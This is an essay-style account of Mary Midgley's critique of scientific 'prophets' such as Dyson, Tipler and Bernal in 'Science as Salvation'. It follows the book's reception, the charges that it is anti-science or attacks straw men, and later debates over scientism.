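No reply to Midgley from Dyson, Barrow or Tipler has come to light. Dyson had already disagreed with the other two about which kind of universe would suit life best. In his lectures, he calculated that life in a collapsing universe would need infinite energy to have even a finite amount of experience, which is why Barrow and Tipler had to find a new source of energy in the collapse. Tipler, in a passage that Finney (1999) quoted on an internet mailing list, argued that an open universe would eventually make it impossible for the opposite sides of a living region to communicate. Each side had picked the kind of universe its hopes required before anyone knew which kind this one was. Dyson, at least, admitted that his "philosophical bias strongly favors an open universe".

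### Persons, programs and purposes

New discoveries in astronomy can't settle Midgley's conceptual objections. She calls it a superstition that people are really the same as computer programs. Barrow and Tipler do hold this view. Gustafson reports that Barrow treats humans as a type of computer and their bodies as its hardware. The charge fits Dyson less well, because his argument requires only that structure matter more than material, and he later denied that life is digital.

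Her *New Blackfriars* essay asserts that the belief is groundless without arguing the point, but Oppy gives an argument. Tipler promised that computers in the far future would resurrect everyone who has ever lived by emulating them. Oppy replies that an emulation is only a perfect representation, and that a computer can represent consciousness without being conscious, just as it can represent flesh and blood without containing any.

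The argument is convincing about flesh but less so about thought, because a computer that emulates a pocket calculator really does add up. Whether the argument applies to consciousness depends on whether consciousness is more like flesh or more like arithmetic, which is what the two sides disagree about. Oppy's second argument avoids this dispute. If the machines built a working robot copy of a dead man, probably no causal chain would connect the two, and the machines could just as well build a separate copy for each minute of his life. These copies could not all be him. This defeats Tipler's resurrection even if programs can be conscious, but it does not apply to Bernal or Dyson, who promise a future for a continuing society rather than resurrection.

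Midgley's other conceptual objection is that the anthropic principle brings purpose into physics while claiming to do without it. As Gustafson quotes her, the view "would not be anthropic if it were not already teleological", meaning that it takes the universe to demand observers and to produce them because it needs them. This objection does not apply to the weak principle, which contains no purpose. Its "must" only expresses an inference from evidence, as when someone sees wet streets and says that it must have rained. The strong principle becomes teleological when its "must" means that the universe had to bring observers about.

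Wheeler's quantum argument, which falls under the subject of chapter 18 of her book, "Quantum Quandaries", seems to supply such a need. But Hallberg points out that observers evolved through specific interactions between particular molecules, so those molecules had to be definite before there was anyone to observe them. Wheeler could reply that an observation does not require awareness, only an irreversible effect on some object of ordinary size. But then a rock might serve as the observer, and the universe would not need conscious ones.

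### Fear of death and appetite for power

Midgley thinks the talk of gathering information hides the real motive, which is "to avoid eventual death". Bernal hardly hides it, since he recommends the brain in its cylinder because its owner would be "better off than a dead man". The best evidence for her view appeared after her book, when Tipler opened *The Physics of Immortality* by telling readers who had lost someone they loved, or who feared death, that modern physics says "Be comforted, you and they shall live again." About three hundred pages later, as Oppy points out, Tipler writes that he does not believe in the Omega Point, because no experiment has yet confirmed it.

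Midgley also finds an appetite for power in these writers, and Bernal's plan to reorganise the stars supports this. Dyson fits her account less well. She says these writers hold that life has no meaning now unless the species will last for ever, but Dyson's opening lecture doesn't claim this. He says he hopes the world is inexhaustible, with always "new worlds to explore", which sounds more like curiosity than fear.

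Neither a theorist's motive nor a theory's history can refute the theory, but a motive may help explain why someone chose one speculation among many. Hallberg had reasoned this way four years before Midgley's book. He argued that evidence could not have led Barrow and Tipler to the future they described, because so many other futures fitted it equally well. He concluded that they were repairing the system of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who first used the name Omega Point and had retold the Christian story of fall and redemption as cosmic evolution. They removed the special spiritual energy that Teilhard had invented and added space travel, but kept his requirement for a closed space in which minds would press together.

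Gustafson thinks Midgley is unfair to Dyson if her complaint is that such writers pass off their wishes as science, because Dyson is more candid than she allows. In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), the book of his own Gifford Lectures, Dyson writes that in looking to the future "we give up immediately any pretext of being scientifically respectable", and that he makes no apology for mixing science with science fiction. His 1979 paper likewise describes the scaling law as purely theoretical and beyond any experimental test. Oppy, who credits Midgley with interesting speculations about motive, says that little of his criticism of Tipler applies to Dyson.

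### Salvation now

Admitting that a vision is only a dream does not answer Midgley's charge of harm, because the dream can still lead people to despise what they have. She thinks it "disastrous", as well as meaningless, to suggest that people may look down on their natural life on Earth. The suggestion treats the biosphere as waste matter and the body as, at best, "a rather unsatisfactory ship" for the intellect, and it encourages contempt for natural feeling. Bernal's parasitic limbs and human zoo fully deserve this criticism. Dyson's paper expresses no such contempt, though it treats the body as replaceable.

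Midgley offers little evidence that these dreams do harm by making people who enjoy Dyson's speculations care less about the Earth. Someone who hopes for descendants in the distant future has a good reason to keep the planet habitable. The distant schemes do not compete with present needs either, because the limits Krauss and Starkman describe would matter only after more than 10⁵⁰ years. Nearer projects do compete for money and attention. In *Cosmic Escapism* she says science fiction has directed an extraordinary amount of attention to weapons and transport, as if these were life's main difficulties, and away from how people behave.

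In her last chapter she argues that people who expect no afterlife have more reason to put things right in this life, because if it is the only one anybody has, it is scandalous that so many spend it in misery. "Salvation is needed now", she writes, and nobody should put it off to "some vaguely planned future state". She wants scientists to help develop a more realistic attitude to the physical world. She also wants people to care about more than other people, and in another essay that Gustafson quotes, she says that being fully human seems to involve an interest in other things, sometimes more than in human ones.

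Midgley ends the *New Blackfriars* essay with the philosophy behind her case, which she takes from Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas avoided choosing between a Christianity that rejected the world and an attractive pagan alternative by developing Aristotle's view that soul and body are continuous, as are feeling and reason. She thinks recognizing this continuity is the remedy for the prophets' habit of treating the intellect as the whole person.

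Tipler claimed the same tradition. He saw an "astonishing similarity" between the medieval soul and a mind that is a computer program, since both are forms that organise matter. But Aquinas thought of the soul as the form of one particular living body, and held that a soul without its body was not the whole person. As a Christian, he therefore hoped for the resurrection of the body. Midgley keeps his account of what a person is but not his belief in life after death, so for her any salvation must come to people in the bodies they have.

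## How the book was received and used

Newspapers, philosophy journals and theology journals reviewed the book, and most of the reviewers liked it. *Theology* paired it with *Understanding the Present* by the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who had praised Midgley in *The Times* for her "robust and acute assault" on popular science. Routledge's page for Midgley's book quotes only praise, so it is a poor guide to the reviewers' objections, but it shows that the book had admirers in the science press. *New Scientist* called it "a cut above most attempts to offer a serious critique of science".

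*Pork Pie in the Sky*, an editorial in *Philosophy*, approves of the book. It says that many people had already protested when scientists tried to extend one method to all knowledge, but that Midgley "strikes new notes" by accusing some of these scientists of self-delusion and "dead-pan dishonesty". The only alternative, it says, is to think them mad. The editorial ends by recalling a Victorian doctor who knew of no women with the power of scientific discovery, and replies that women can write good books of philosophy.

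### Is the book against science?

The same editorial predicted that people would call Midgley unscientific, or even anti-scientific, and defended her on the grounds that her questions about science are moral and philosophical rather than scientific. That is true, but someone could ask such questions out of hostility, so whether the charge is fair depends on what she says about science itself.

Gustafson warned religious readers who enjoy attacking science that the title might attract them but the book would not support them. Midgley rejects the idea that all knowledge is just a social construction. She says science, like history and the study of language, matters because people need to understand the world they live in. Gustafson added that Midgley's arguments do not make traditional theology any easier to reconcile with modern science.

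Critics still made this charge, mostly about her later writing. In a 1997 lecture for Amnesty, which the Times Higher Education Supplement printed in shortened form, Midgley argued that people who distrust science are usually reacting to an ideology presented as science. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had said that science alone could solve hunger, poverty and superstition. She thought that he and many others expected science to provide the moral guidance that once came from religion. She also described behaviourist psychologists who told parents not to show affection to small children, and "scientific management", which treated factory workers as parts of the production line. She called this sort of thing "a travesty of real science".

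Riley, who worked at University College London's medical school, called the lecture "a thinly veiled attack on science". He defined science as a method and concluded that it cannot have responsibilities. He also argued that scientific management has nothing to do with science, and that science cannot deal with ethics, since he doubted that anyone could test good and evil by experiment. He agreed with Midgley more than he seems to have noticed. She too denied that scientific management was real science, and she criticised Nehru for expecting an ethic from science. They disagreed about who should answer for the ideology. The behaviourists were professional psychologists giving advice in the name of science, and defining science as a method does not show that other scientists had no duty to object.

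Ormell (1997), in *Ignorance and distrust*, a letter to the same paper, was friendlier but raised a more awkward objection. He thought Midgley had identified the problem "admirably", though he suspected that some public hostility was only the self-defence of people who could not follow the science. But he rejected Gaia, the idea that living things and their surroundings form one self-regulating system, which she had mentioned as a hopeful development in biology. He called it a "religion substitute" and wishful thinking, the same accusation she had made against the prophets. This likeness alone does not discredit Gaia, but by her own standard she should have given readers reasons for it, and she gave none in the printed lecture.

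Midgley's targets included the chemist Peter Atkins, and the 1992 book quotes his announcement that "Complete knowledge is just within our grasp." In a later online debate, *Atkins vs Midgley*, Atkins said he was sorry that she had "such an animus against the role of science". He argued that science will explain all of existence, and she argued that it is one field of inquiry among others. Someone can deny that physics will answer every question without ill will towards physics, so this disagreement is not evidence of an animus.

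### The straw-man charge

Critics have also accused Midgley of attacking views nobody holds, a charge that goes back to her quarrel with the biologist Richard Dawkins. In a 1979 article on his book *The Selfish Gene*, she wrote that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". Dawkins had used "selfish" as a metaphor for genes whose effects help copies of them to spread. *Midgley Steps in it Again* (2005), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory, says that she misrepresented "virtually every aspect" of his argument and that she later apologised for her intemperate tone.

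Butterflies and Wheels' *Fighting Straw Men* makes the charge more carefully. Midgley held Dawkins responsible for how readers might take the word "selfish", although he had said repeatedly that he was not recommending selfishness. The article argues that, by the same rule, she is responsible when creationists use her phrase "evolution as a religion", although she had explained that she did not mean evolution was false. This is a fair point, since the standard she applied to Dawkins should also apply to her.

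Neither article is about *Science as Salvation*. The charge is harder to sustain against that book because Midgley quotes the writers she criticizes at length. Barrow and Tipler did write that life would gain control of all matter. Her paraphrases of Dyson and Monod are less reliable than her quotations.

Ćirković (2002), in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography of research on the far future of the universe, lists *Science as Salvation* as an "over-skeptical and often-rhetorical critique" of Tipler's theory. He gives no argument for this, and he had an interest in the matter, having tried with the philosopher Nick Bostrom to turn Barrow and Tipler's final principle into a serious hypothesis. His bibliography is a better reply to Midgley than his comment, because its more than 170 entries show that physicists could study the remote future as an ordinary research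 topic. But many of the entries are about stars, black holes and the expansion of space, and contain no promises of any kind. Ćirković makes much the same distinction Midgley would have made when he says that the works on life and intelligence are "on a different footing", because nobody yet has a deep, predictive theory of either.

### How much do the prophets matter?

The New World Reader's reviewer agreed with Midgley about writers like Tipler and Dyson but wondered "how much of a problem" she had found. The reviewer called them an "extreme minority in science" and said most of their colleagues look down on their speculation.

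Midgley had already answered this objection in *New Blackfriars*. She said that these writers were respected scientists, that journalists spread their ideas widely even if learned reviewers looked down on them, and that the ideas often appeared in science fiction, which had a huge readership. She thought it "a bit naive about the way belief works" to reply that nobody really believes them. People absorb a general picture of the world from such writing, and it affects how they think.

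Midgley was right that the writers had standing, but scientists can respect Dyson's physics without respecting his prophecies. Her claim about influence needs evidence that she does not give. She could cite Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which sold millions of copies and ended with the hope that a complete theory would let us "know the mind of God". But that hope is mild compared with the promises Barrow and Tipler make near the end of a long, technical book that far fewer people read. Science and science fiction also influence each other. Dyson took his living dust cloud from a novel, so the prophets may partly be repeating ideas the public already had.

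The reviewer partly withdrew the objection, admitting that Tipler and Dyson are more in the public eye than the ordinary scientist trying to save an ecosystem. In an essay in the same issue, Jack Lang asked whether the public pays any attention to such people. His only evidence was that their ideas were popular in Internet newsgroups, and he conceded that people online in 1995 tended to like technological speculation anyway. The objection therefore still counts against any claim that these writers shape a whole culture, but it doesn't defend their arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on how many physicists share them.

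Gustafson thought the theories do "filter through popular culture", but noted that Monod, Barrow and Dyson were not household names even among theologians. He thought the effects of technology mattered more to most people. His example was the attempt to transplant animal organs into humans, which he called a "Promethean effort to overcome our mortality", and he suggested spending the money on poverty and the environment instead. This is not a very good example of a search for salvation, because a patient who needs a kidney is usually hoping to live some years longer rather than forever.

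His other question, which is harder for Midgley, was what readers should do with the "deeper human qualities" that lead eminent scientists to write such things. He believed that religious feelings, or at least religious questions, lay behind them. He recalled a biophysicist and a primatologist who discussed a religious meditation on nature and both said, "I like that. I wish I could prove it." He wanted readers to engage with such people sympathetically as well as critically. He also wanted churches to revise their own ideas in conversation with the sciences, though they would have to give reasons for whatever they gave up.

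Midgley honours wonder at nature and never asks scientists to do without a world-picture, so she could accept some of this. But she explains the prophets' writing mostly by their fear of death and love of power. Gustafson's explanation can also be true of the same people. Dyson may have had a serious religious question and a bad answer to it, and refuting the answer would leave the question unanswered.

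### Scientism without salvation

The philosopher Ian James Kidd has tried to bring Midgley into more recent debates about scientism. In his 2015 essay *Doing Science an Injustice*, he finds imperialistic, salvific and absolutist urges, all connected, in the scientism she criticised. Wilson's plan to move ethics into biology is a good example of the imperialistic urge, and the Omega Point is a good example of the salvific one. Atkins's belief that complete knowledge is close looks absolutist. The distinction is useful because a writer can have one urge without the others, as Wilson could make ethics part of biology without promising eternal life.

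A year earlier, Kidd's *Doing Away With Scientism* had said that scientism is usually seen as excessive admiration for science, a false idea of its history and methods, and contempt for other subjects, with no mention of salvation. In *Conceptions of philosophy and the challenges of scientism*, Kidd (2021) complained that the current literature neglects Midgley, to its loss. He also distinguishes philosophers who think their subject aims mainly at truth from those who think it aims at living well, which may explain the neglect. Much of the recent argument over scientism is about which methods produce knowledge, whereas Midgley wanted to know what people were living by.

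Ladyman's *Scientism with a Humane Face* (2018) is a good test of how far Midgley's criticism reaches, because he accepts the label "scientism" and argues for it. He jokes at the start that scientism "can be redeemed for our salvation", but the position he defends offers no salvation. He mainly claims that no subject is off limits to science in principle. Where science conflicts with common sense, religion or tradition, he thinks public policy and education should follow science. He does not say that all knowledge comes from science, because memory, perception and testimony also supply it, and no experiment could establish such a claim. He prefers to call scientism a stance, a set of commitments and values that a person adopts, and he defends it by comparing the record of science with that of other kinds of inquiry.

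Much of Ladyman's position agrees with Midgley's. He says that science cannot tell people what their ends should be, that the arts and humanities deserve high esteem, and that nobody should defer to scientists outside their own expertise. He is "very sceptical about grand metaphysical claims" that people draw from speculative theories, and this scepticism would rule out the Omega Point as firmly as Midgley does. His stance looks like what she calls open-eyed faith, so her case against salvation through science does not apply to it.

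Midgley's 1997 examples raise a difficulty for one part of Ladyman's defence. He says that the scientific understanding of human beings has developed alongside universal human rights and kinder treatment of people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia. But the behaviourists who told parents to withhold affection also claimed to understand people scientifically. Ladyman can answer that this was bad science, and he harshly criticises managers who use numbers to disguise value judgements. But if he credits science with the humane results and blames the cruel ones on bad science, science's moral record will look good whatever happens. His claim about knowledge does not depend on that record.

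Baron, in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of (Ideological) Scientism*, defends something closer to what Midgley attacked. He treats scientism as a set of ideologies for political reform, says people should judge their effects case by case, and argues that problems like climate change justify some scientism of this kind. Midgley could accept the case-by-case test and still reply that people learn from climate science what will happen if they go on burning coal, but their reasons for caring about those who will suffer come from elsewhere.

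### From physics to technology

PhilArchive lists 29 works that cite Midgley's book, including a paper on myths in science teaching and an encyclopedia entry on information technology and moral values. Lang's 1995 essay was an early attempt to apply the book to artificial intelligence. He discussed an article by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who expected robots to inherit the earth and wrote that "we", once free of biology, would have "the option of immortality". Lang asked who this "we" could be, since human beings are biological. He also borrowed Midgley's point that information is for use, and complained that Minsky spoke of wisdom but discussed only the capacity to memorise. The second objection is stronger, because Minsky would deny that a person has to be biological.

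According to a summary of her series on the Gifford Lectures site, written after her death in 2018, Midgley thought the age of science as salvation was ending. Its author thinks society has instead moved its need for salvation "from science to tech", and cites the veneration of Elon Musk as the evidence. But people can admire a businessman without expecting him to save them. Making the case as Midgley made hers would require quoting what technologists promise and examining their reasons. No detailed study of this kind from 2025 or 2026, applying her book to transhumanism or artificial intelligence, has been found.
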